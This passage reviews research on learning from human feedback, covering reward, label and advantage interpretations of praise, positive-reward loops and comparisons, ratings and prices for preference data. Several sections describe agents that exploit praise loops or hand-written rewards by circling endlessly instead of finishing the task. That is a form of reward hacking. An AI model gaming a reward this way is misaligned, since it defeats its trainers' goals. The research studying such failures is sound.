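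Most of the evidence comes from small studies in which people taught simple agents in games or on grids, so the exact figures may not carry over to harder tasks.

### Three ways to interpret praise

Suppose a dog stands on a garden path, one step from the door of a house, and its trainer wants it to go in. The trainer gives 1 point for a step towards the door, −0.5 for a step back and 10 for going in, which ends the lesson.

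Standard reinforcement learning treats these points as *reward* and adds them up. Going straight in earns 10, while each step back and forward again earns 0.5. If later points count in full, the dog gets the most points by walking back and forth forever, like the delivery van when its learned rewards were too high.

*Policy shaping* treats each press as a *label* that marks an action as right or wrong in that situation. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The version in Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, assumes that a trainer's verdict is correct with probability C. If the trainer has praised an action d more times than they have criticised it, the probability that the action is good is

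C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The researchers set C to 0.7, so one instance of praise gives 70% and three give 93%. The agent does not add up points along a route, so it gains nothing by circling. The labels favour stepping forward, so the dog goes in.

COACH treats feedback as the *advantage* of an action over the learner's current behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed it to raise or lower the probability of an action in proportion to the feedback that action receives. It does not choose actions to earn future praise either, so a dog that learned this way would also go in.

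Labels and advantages differ once the learner improves. Suppose the dog used to run through the flower bed but now takes a long way round, and the trainer praises it three times. Later the dog learns the shortest path but still takes the long way sometimes, and the trainer scolds it three times for this. As labels, the praise and the scolding cancel out and leave the probability that the long way is right at 50%. As advantages, both are correct, because the long way is better than trampling the flowers and worse than the shortest path.

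TAMER, the other early method, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to a discount factor of 0.

### Loops of praise

A discount factor makes circling less attractive. From the step beside the door, walking back and forth forever is worth (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. At 0.9 this is about 2, so the dog does better by going in for the reward of 10. At 0.99 it is about 25, so the dog stays outside.

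In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that researchers discounted future rewards unusually heavily when the rewards came from people. Several had used discount factors of 0.7 or 0.75, whereas factors for programmed rewards are rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone suspected that heavy discounting worked because people give too much praise. In two earlier experiments, 46 people had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a weak car out of a valley, and 45 of them gave more praise than criticism. The 45 included eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

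To test the idea, Knox and Stone trained new agents using rewards from models of the feedback that 19 people had given in the car task. All 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. At a factor of 1, every agent received more predicted praise per attempt than at 0, even though it never finished the task.

The 19 people had been training an agent that ignored later feedback, and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and varied the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the robot looks. The robots succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the learned model of their feedback contained at least one loop of moves with a positive total reward. People adapted to some extent, since most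 of those training robots with a factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism than praise. But half of the trainers who mostly criticised still created such a loop.

#### Making the task continue

Reaching the water ended the task, so the robot received no more praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty for finishing by returning the robot to the start each time and having the algorithm treat all the attempts as one unending task. With 107 new trainers, success rates were similar for every discount factor below 1.

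Looking ahead now helped, because the robots could learn the goal as well as which moves to make. Of 19 robots successfully trained with a factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares off the usual route. When the researchers blocked the route, nine of the 19 found another way. Only two of the 26 successful robots with factors of 0.9 or 1 did so, and none with lower factors did.

However, the algorithm in this experiment could update its estimates for the whole maze about 40 times between moves. In larger tasks, an agent can usually consider only what is near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed a similar limit, the median robot took 250 moves to first find the water, compared with 70 without the limit. Praise raised the estimated value of squares near the robot, but distant squares stayed at zero, so the robot kept returning to squares it had already visited.

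### What people mean by praise

Several experiments suggest that trainers use rewards to communicate with the learner, rather than as incentives that it will try to maximize. If they thought of rewards as incentives, they would rarely create loops of praise, in which the learner can keep collecting rewards by repeating the same actions.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time and attach it to a particular object by clicking on it. The instructions called these rewards feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do. Even so, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Leaving a bowl or tray on the shelf achieves nothing, so the researchers interpret these rewards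 as hints to use the object next. The algorithm had no way to process a reward as a hint and credited it to what had already happened.

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people praised more than they criticised even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned much. Some participants said they thought she would learn better from praise. The researchers also suspect that people stopped criticising because Sophie did not visibly react to it. Changing the interface can help. Cederborg and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people used the evaluation button less for encouragement when they had a separate encouragement button.

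#### Praise as communication

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people give feedback that suits a learner trying to maximise it. They asked 39 people to train 24 virtual dogs to follow a path into a house and stay out of the garden. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses to six steps that form a loop through the path and the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20.

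Participants did not seem to assume that dogs ignore the future. When asked, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. But no dog in this experiment walked the whole loop, so participants had little chance to notice the problem.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and the dog walked the loop on the last day. The total was positive for 24 of them and averaged 0.67 across the group. People also gradually reduced their praise for correct steps as the dog improved. Some trainers therefore give feedback in a way that would discourage circling, though the dog followed a script and circled only once, which gave them little time to react.

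People might learn to stop rewarding loops when they train a real learner. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) included experiments in which algorithms learned from people's feedback as they gave it. Some algorithms tried to maximise the feedback, while others treated it as a signal of what was correct. Across all the experiments, people had a strong bias towards using feedback as a signal. People seem to see punishment in a similar way. In experiments in *Punishment*, they expected a punishment that sends a message without imposing a loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

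These results support treating praise as a label, but people do not all label the same thing. In the first 2015 experiment, one group of 17 participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded steps that stayed on the path, even when those steps took the dog away from the house. An agent that took the second group's feedback as labels on actions would learn that walking away was correct. Most of that group had mentioned the house when asked about the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood the goal.

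### How well labels work

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man and marked moves as correct or bad. A learning agent then chose its moves using both each person's judgements and what it learned from the game's score. For comparison, they created a simulated teacher that marked any departure from one winning strategy as bad.

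| Source of judgements | Average score on one board | Average score on a second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People's judgements helped more than the simulated teacher's, probably because people accepted several ways of winning. The agent would eventually have mastered these boards without help, so the scores measure how much the judgements sped up learning. The researchers ran the agent 30 times with each person's data and counted every run separately, which makes the averages look more certain than they would be for a new group of people.

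On average, participants gave no verdict on 30% of moves. This silence is hard to interpret because someone who says nothing may approve, disapprove or be unsure. When the researchers told people that the agent would treat silence as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371. When they told people that the agent would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better, the scores were 459 and 410, close to those with no instruction about silence.

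The formula also assumes that a trainer's errors are independent. As the researchers acknowledge, someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. Three praises of a move from the same person therefore justify less confidence than the 93% that the formula gives.

### How feedback changes as the learner improves

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people give the same action different feedback over the course of training, although using fixed labels means assuming that the right verdict stays the same. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

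In each group, the dog took the same route on its first two attempts. Depending on the group, it crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe but long route, or took the shortest safe route. On the third attempt, the dog took the long route in every group. The table shows how people judged the first step of that attempt and what feedback they would give if they reported advantage exactly.

| Dog's earlier route | Feedback expected from advantage | Average feedback | Median feedback |
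|---|---|---|---|
| Through the forbidden squares | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Long but safe | About 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest safe | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise, which a single fixed standard cannot explain. But their feedback did not match advantage closely. The group whose dog repeated its usual route gave the lowest average score, even though the dog was doing no worse than before. The difference between that group's score and the score from the group whose dog got worse was not statistically significant. Perhaps people expect a learner to improve and criticise it when it doesn't.

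COACH can tolerate some of this, because its mathematics works if feedback equals the action's expected total minus any amount that depends only on the situation. A trainer who is 10 points too harsh or too generous about every action available in a situation does not change what COACH learns on average. The error pushes the probability of each action in the same direction when that action is taken, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the pushes cancel out. The errors do not cancel out when trainers praise any step that stays on the path, because these trainers favour some actions over others for the wrong reason.

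#### COACH and TAMER on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH and TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball. The robot learned each one in under two minutes with COACH. With TAMER, it learned three but failed at the two that the trainer tried to build up from simpler parts.

Praise could make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove forward. TAMER learns to predict feedback as a number, so a single reward lowered the very high prediction created by the earlier burst. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes staying still more likely.

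The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, such as giving less praise once the robot had learned something. The comparison shows that COACH can work very well with a skilled trainer, but not how well either method would work for an ordinary user.

People also differ in whether they reduce their feedback as training goes on. Sophie's trainers increased their rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, and some said they had realised only after a while that their feedback was working. Ho and colleagues' participants reduced the size of their praise as the dog improved. A trainer who gives less feedback may be satisfied, tired or convinced that the agent is ignoring them.

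### Naming a better action

A trainer who can tell the agent what to do next does not need to hint at it with rewards. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of feedback by having 20 students help an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Ten students judged the car's last action as good or bad, and ten told it to accelerate left or right. At each step, students had half a second to respond and could choose to do nothing.

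The advisers were almost twice as accurate as the judges. They also gave feedback on more than twice as many steps and used nearly twice as large a share of their opportunities to give it. On average, 66.22% of the judges' verdicts were positive.

The accuracy gap is suspiciously large, so this may be weaker evidence for advice than it looks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the judges were right at most a little more than half the time, even though the researchers had explained the solution to everyone beforehand. Pressing keys at random would have made them right about half the time.

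Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow reactions explain much of the gap. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so some responses would have arrived a step late. A late "left" is usually still correct, because the best direction usually stays the same from one step to the next, but a late "bad" can be applied to a different action, because an untrained agent chooses almost at random. Advisers made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, which supports this explanation.

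The experiment is therefore better evidence about fast tasks than about how well people judge actions. In the Pac-Man recordings, the character stood still after each move to give people time to respond. A similar pause in this experiment might have removed much of the judges' disadvantage.

The researchers set their threshold for statistical significance at 0.1146, equal to the p-value of one of their results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and number of steps remain significant, but the difference in the share of opportunities used does not.

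Advice can also carry more information. Naming one of eight possible actions conveys three bits, while a verdict of good or bad conveys one. But the adviser has to know which action is best, whereas Bignold and colleagues argue that a judge does not need to know the solution. Their claim is more plausible for judgements of results than of single actions. For example, the car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it sometimes has to accelerate away from its goal to build up speed. Someone who did not know this might tell it to keep driving towards the goal, and might also mark the correct move as bad, but they could still see whether the car reached the top.

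### When people can recognise success but not produce it

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), by Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, shows how often people may be unable to demonstrate a solution even in a simple game. The researchers asked 36 people to score a physical robot as it played the card game Set. Each card has a number, shape, colour and fill, and the player looks for three cards that are all the same or all different in each of these features.

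Checking three cards takes only a few comparisons, but there are 220 ways to choose three from the 12 on a board, and only one was correct on each board in this study. Participants tried each board before the robot did, and failed to find the answer within a minute on 173 of 288 attempts (60%). With the same time limit, the researchers would have had no demonstration for most attempts.

The same people gave the robot an average of 9.87 out of 10 when it chose correctly. Their average score was almost the same whether or not they had solved the board themselves. However, they saw the correct answer before the robot played, and a sound signalled whether it had succeeded. The study shows that people who are given the answer can score work they could not have done themselves, but it does not test how well people would recognise a solution without help.

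A correction can be as hard to give as a demonstration. A participant might see that the robot's three cards break the rule on colour without knowing how to fix them. Each board has only one solution, so replacing a single card works only if the other two already belong to that solution. Otherwise, the participant has to find most of the solution to correct the robot.

#### Consistent scores that teach badly

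Participants disagreed about how to score the robot's failures. Some gave credit for cards that belonged to the solution, and others for features that satisfied the rules. A simple formula based on these two quantities explained, on average, 84% of the variation in a person's scores. The cards alone had a measurable effect on the scores of nine people, the features alone on those of seven, and both on those of 20.

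Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score millions of simulated boards, then trained a separate model on each set of scores. On new boards with eight cards, the models chose correctly 62.9% of the time on average, with a range of 3.2% to 100%. Guessing would be correct about 1.8% of the time. People who knew more about machine learning or had played Set before did not produce significantly better models.

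The formulas were simplified versions of how people scored, and the robot did not learn during the sessions. Real trainers might have changed their approach after seeing the robot fail. Even so, the study confirms with a physical robot that people given the same goal reward different things. It also shows that a consistent scoring method can be hard for a model to learn from. A model can predict credit for matching features from the three chosen cards alone, but to predict credit for cards in the solution, it must first find the solution.

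#### Showing a task and leading a learner through it

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people systematically changed how they performed a task when they were trying to teach it. For example, a teacher might take an unnecessary detour to make it obvious which squares to avoid. An algorithm that assumes the person is simply doing the task as well as possible could conclude that the detour was valuable in itself.

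A trainer can sometimes lead a learner through a task instead of performing it. MacGlashan and colleagues used a method from animal training to teach their robot to drive to a cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it one large reward on arrival. The learning algorithm, COACH, spread this reward over the whole approach, but applied smaller rewards mainly to the last second or so. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. The trainer had to know where the robot should go and be able to lead it there, but didn't have to choose its individual movements.

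## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and numbers

The people who scored the card-playing robot gave credit for different things. Raters who agree about the work can also use the scale differently, so that one person's 5 out of 7 means the same as another's 7. Picking the better of two answers doesn't require deciding what a 5 means, which is the main reason for thinking that people compare more reliably than they rate.

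Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1927 work by the psychologist Thurstone for the view that relative judgements are easier to give than absolute ones. But according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), developers began training language models on comparisons without having evaluated how reliable those comparisons were. Experiments testing whether relative judgements are easier have given mixed results.

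### Scale use and standardising

Suppose Ana and Ben each score the same three chatbot answers from 1 to 7.

| | Ana's score | Ben's score | Ana, standardised | Ben, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Answer B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer C | 5 | 1 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

Ana and Ben rank the answers in the same order, but Ana gives the worst answer, C, the same score that Ben gives the best answer, A. If Ben had scored only A and Ana only C, the developer would have recorded a tie.

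To standardise a score, the developer subtracts the rater's average and divides by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread. Ana's average is 6 and her standard deviation is 0.82, while Ben's are 3 and 1.63. After standardising, their scores are the same. Comparisons remove this difference between raters without any calculation, as long as the same person sees both answers.

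Standardising can also remove real differences. If the answers Ben rated had been worse than the ones Ana rated, his low scores would have been correct, and standardising would have raised them anyway. The method works best when each rater scores a large random selection from the same pool of answers.

Yes-or-no feedback also depends on how strict the rater is. If Ana and Ben each approve any answer they would score 5 or higher, Ben approves one of the three and Ana approves all of them, so her approvals don't show how she ranks the answers.

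### Whether people compare more consistently than they rate

The best evidence for comparisons comes from an experiment in which the same people both rated and compared the same items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

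| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each expert's ranking with the group's | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Agreement between experts on single pairs (kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total time for all 15 experts | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

For the second row, the researchers converted ratings into choices by counting the painting with the higher score as the winner.

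The experts used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. But adding a point to every score, or stretching the scale, leaves a ranking unchanged, so neither can explain the gap in the first row. Coarse scores can explain part of it, because an expert with five possible scores for 50 paintings has to tie at least 18% of all pairs, and one who mostly gives 1s and 5s ties far more.

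The rankings based on comparisons also used much more data. For each quality, a painting appeared in about 24 comparisons but received only one score, so random errors in the comparisons had more chance to average out. In the second row, which avoids this problem, comparisons still do modestly better. However, the experts always made their comparisons last, when they already knew the paintings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have had some effect.

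A developer who can pay for seven hours of expert time might do better to collect ratings from many experts than comparisons from one. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the one from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and produced a ranking that correlated 0.910 with the one from all five experts' ratings. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because three of the five experts will naturally resemble the whole group more than one does.

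#### Translations

Kreutzer and colleagues found no clear advantage for comparisons over ratings. An earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users of a shopping site had failed, which gave them reason to study reliability. In the new experiment, 16 students fluent in German and English rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Both groups judged a quarter of their items twice.

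| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |

Students agreed with one another about as much when comparing as when rating, and slightly more on ratings once these were standardised. They repeated their own comparisons more consistently than their own ratings, but there were so few students that this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the pairs that differed most in quality on an automatic measure, which should have made comparing easier.

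Filtering also affected the two formats differently. When the researchers kept only the most self-consistent people, agreement rose to 0.506 among the eight who had given ratings, but only to 0.391 among the five who had compared pairs. When the researchers instead removed the items that raters disagreed about most, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons (0.352) than for ratings (0.324). Students found comparisons hard when two translations were similar or similarly bad, so ambiguous pairs may have caused much of the disagreement.

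Ratings were more useful than comparisons for training. A reward model trained on ratings ranked new translations more accurately, and the translation system trained with it improved by 1.1 points, compared with 0.8 for comparisons, on BLEU, a standard score for similarity to a reference translation. But the researchers saw the same pattern when they replaced the students' feedback with simulated feedback calculated from reference translations. The simulated feedback contained no human inconsistency, so the advantage of ratings probably came from the information in the scores or from the training method, not from more reliable raters.

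Zhao and colleagues cite a translation study in which people agreed more when they marked errors in two translations side by side than when they marked one at a time. In the HelpSteer data described earlier, before filtering, raters agreed only slightly more on which of two responses was better than on how helpful a single response was. Comparisons seem somewhat more consistent in some tasks, but the advantage is too small and variable to assume without a pilot.

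### Thumbs up or a score out of ten

A developer who asks people to judge items one at a time must also choose how many points to put on the scale. A good-or-bad rating doesn't show how strongly people feel. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) gives the example of two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic management, that might each receive 60% approval. A finer scale could show that people feel much more strongly about the abortion policy.

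People may not be able to use a finer scale consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues tested this in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023) with 90 people recruited online, who watched three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half marked each clip good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the same 100 clips twice without being told that they would repeat.

| | How often people repeated their first answer |
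|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exactly the same | 25.2% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% |

If scores on an 11-point scale count as consistent when they differ by no more than 2 points, someone picking at random would be consistent about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for someone picking good or bad at random. Real people favour some parts of the scale, which raises the 40% figure, so the two formats are probably about equally consistent. The finer scale also took no more effort to use, as both groups needed just under 30 minutes on average.

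People who gave scores changed their standards more. Between the first and second viewing, the overall pattern of feedback changed significantly for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave verdicts. Scores also differed more between people, so combining raw scores from several raters is risky.

Yu and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's feedback using TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's feedback. Models trained on raw scores performed slightly worse than models trained on good-or-bad verdicts. The researchers then rescaled each person's scores by sorting them into a favourable and an unfavourable group and giving more weight to scores that clearly belonged to one group. Models trained on the rescaled scores earned 4.22 points more on average than models trained on verdicts, on a task where possible results ranged from −50 to 14.

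Counting every score above 5 as good did not produce this gain, so where each person draws the line between good and bad seems to matter. The researchers tested their method on the same data that prompted its design, and on one easy task, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### When ratings and choices contradict each other

The format could also change which answer people prefer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human feedback on 500 pairs of chatbot answers. One group scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 7, and another group picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers then checked whether the scores and the comparisons favoured the same answer.

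The two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs, but most of these were not outright contradictions:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | about 45% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Different people gave the two kinds of feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the two formats in the table agree 63% of the time. The format may still have an effect, because the majority views of two groups should normally agree more than one person agrees with a majority. But the similar figures suggest that ordinary disagreement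 accounts for much of the 60%.

The researchers asked some participants for their reasons. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while people who rated each answer separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The paper's summary describes the opposite tendency, with ratings favouring dense answers and comparisons favouring accurate ones. A few explanations from different people are not enough to establish which tendency is more common.

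#### Preference reversals

Older gambling experiments give clearer evidence that a format can change an answer, because the same people responded in both formats. A 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90 both pay $9 on average. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that, with pairs like this, people often chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

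These reversals don't look like random mistakes, because people were much less likely to do the opposite, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the likely win. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, because it is also in dollars, and don't lower it enough to reflect the odds. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

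A developer cannot remove this kind of contradiction by collecting more answers, because each format shifts people's answers in a consistent direction. The reversals also do not show which format reflects what people really want. Because the experiments used gambles, they do not show how often people reverse themselves when judging chatbot answers. To measure that, a developer would have to ask the same people for both kinds of feedback, repeat some items within each format, and check whether their answers differ more between formats than between repeats.

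The format can also affect which system looks better in a test. Bansal and colleagues used feedback from a language model to train two reward models, one on comparisons and one on ratings. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. When people compared the picked answers with those of a reference chatbot, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons alone may therefore overestimate the improvement.

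### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfectly reliable comparison does not show how much better the winner is. Suppose a developer is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, by comparing their answers to three questions. On one question, A avoids a dangerous medical error that B makes. On the other two, B's wording is slightly better. If avoiding the error is worth 100 points and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, A is far better overall, even though B wins two of the three comparisons.

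*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this example to introduce a proof that no training method can always find the best model from such comparisons alone. A second developer might agree with the first on which answer is better for each question but care more about wording than about medical errors. The two developers would supply identical comparisons, so any method would give them the same chatbot, which would be the wrong one for one of them.

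The usual logistic formula estimates how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better, by assuming that a larger majority means a larger difference. But nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious typing error, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would score the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to measure the size of the majority.

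The proof covers comparisons between answers to the same question. It does not apply if people can also compare improvements across questions, for example by saying whether they would rather fix the medical error or both pieces of wording. Such comparisons reveal relative importance without requiring a number, though raters would have to consider several answers at once.

#### Asking what an improvement is worth

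Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas an answer scored 5 out of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as one scored 1. Five people gave prices for over 25,000 pairs of answers, but did not actually pay them. The raters informally reported that adding a price made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer.

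The researchers trained one model on the prices and another on the choices alone, then used both to predict the prices of held-back pairs. The model trained on prices had a 55.92% lower squared error. This shows that the prices followed a pattern a model could learn. It is weaker evidence that prices lead to better chatbots, because both models were tested on predicting prices and only one had trained on them. The model trained on choices also had no way to learn the units, so part of its error may have come from using a different scale.

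Another experiment avoided this problem. Raters gave choices and prices for three questions on which two chatbots differed, then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Prices gave an acceptable result in 44 of these and choices in 16, because either result counted as acceptable when the rater liked the chatbots equally. However, raters who had just priced three improvements may have added up those prices when asked for an overall view, which would favour training on prices.

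The researchers also trained full chatbot models on the human data, using either prices or choices. Both methods favoured the answer people preferred in only about 51% of held-out pairs. When pairs with higher prices counted for more, the figure was 56.7% for prices and 52.8% for choices. On a separate test against GPT-4, training on prices raised the win rate from 3.8% to 5.9%. The paper describes this as winning almost 55% more often, which is correct but makes a small improvement sound large.

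Raters may also have different budgets or ideas of what a dollar is worth. Dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation deals with this, but it also treats everyone as caring equally about the answers overall. Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals by comparing prices with choices, so prices may also introduce distortions. For now, the evidence supports collecting prices or some other measure of importance alongside choices rather than instead of them.

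### Ties, "can't tell" and strength of preference

A simpler way to get some of this information is to let raters say whether one answer is slightly or much better. The small test with users' own ChatGPT histories suggested that people may also repeat strong preferences more consistently than slight ones. But "much better" is a rating of the difference, so raters may use it differently, as they do any other scale. Raters also need to know whether it describes the size of the difference or their confidence, since they could be certain that one answer is slightly better or only suspect that it is much better.

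Allowing ties adds information too, because a tie suggests that the difference is small. To use ties, Zhao and colleagues fitted an extended version of the logistic formula. If two paintings have underlying scores q₁ and q₂, then

P(first wins) = e^q₁ / (e^q₁ + e^q₂ + ν e^((q₁ + q₂)/2))

P(tie) = ν e^((q₁ + q₂)/2) / (e^q₁ + e^q₂ + ν e^((q₁ + q₂)/2))

Here ν measures how readily people declare ties. If ν is 1 and the paintings have equal scores, the first painting is equally likely to win, tie or lose. If ν is still 1 but the first painting's score is higher by 2, it wins 67% of the time, ties 24% and loses 9%.

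People differ widely in how readily they declare ties. The share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across the painting experts, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that frequent ties hide real differences in quality. But an expert who sees no difference will also seem to disagree with colleagues who guess at a winner. Without a tie option, that expert would have to guess too, which adds noise when only one person judges each pair.

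A tie also doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out. A developer can ask raters one extra question to find out, or offer "both good" and "both bad" as separate options.

A form for comparing answers should offer "can't tell" as a separate option from a tie. When a rater understands two medical answers and finds them equally good, the tie is useful information about the answers. If the form offers only "equal", a rater who doesn't know enough medicine to judge will choose it too, and the model will learn that an answer it should avoid is as good as the correct one. Researchers in the first van experiment kept the two separate. If raters often choose "can't tell" on one subject, the developer probably needs different raters for it.

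### Sorting answers into groups

Comparing items two at a time is slow when there are many. If a rater puts four answers in order, the developer gets six comparisons from one task. A rater can also sort items into a better and a worse group, and each item in the better group should then beat each item in the worse one. With three items in one group and four in the other, that gives 12 comparisons.

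Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a display that arranges many clips of a simulated robot by similarity. Users can browse the clips, collect them into two groups and say which group is closer to what they want. In an evaluation with experts, this method produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairwise comparison. In a simulation study of six robot tasks, the resulting behaviour earned 69.34% more reward.

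A developer learns less than the number of preferences suggests, because preferences from the same grouping are not independent. If the rater carelessly puts one bad clip in the better group of three, all four of its comparisons with the other group may be wrong. A developer who counts them as four separate opinions will be too confident in the mistake. Grouping also doesn't rank the clips within a group, so a rater still has to compare the best few directly if the developer needs to know which is best.

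### Writing the reward function by hand

Writing a whole reward function is error-prone, even for people who can put a number on an answer and have expert knowledge of how learning algorithms use rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing reward functions and found systematic mistakes. Kompatscher and colleagues call reward design perhaps the most decisive and most challenging part of applying reinforcement learning.

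The experts typically assigned each action a number based on how good it seemed in a given situation. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of these numbers, so numbers that look sensible individually can reward an agent for going back and forth forever, as trainers' praise for good steps did.

Experts also adjusted their numbers by trial and error until an algorithm learned the task. Booth and colleagues found that the resulting reward function can suit one algorithm and its settings but work badly with another. A good result with the first algorithm therefore does not show that the numbers describe the goal correctly.

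A designer can check such a function by taking several complete runs, including strange ones such as endless shuttling, deciding which of each pair is better, and calculating whether the better run has the higher total. This would expose a reward for shuttling, but it cannot catch a strange behaviour that nobody thought to include.

### Which format to use

The best format depends on what the developer will do with the feedback and how much of the raters' time is available.

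| What the developer needs | Suitable format | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| To choose between similar answers to one question | Comparison, with ties and "can't tell" | The winner may still be bad |
| To judge many items in little time | Ratings, standardised for each rater | Raters who saw easier or harder items |
| To decide whether an answer is good enough to use | Ratings with a described example for each score | Standards that drift over time |
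| To decide which improvements matter most | Choices with prices, or comparisons across questions | Prices that distort preferences |
| To react to single actions as they happen | Good or bad, or a short scale | Different thresholds for "good" |
| To find the few best of many behaviours | Sorting into groups, then comparing the best | One mistake that affects many pairs |

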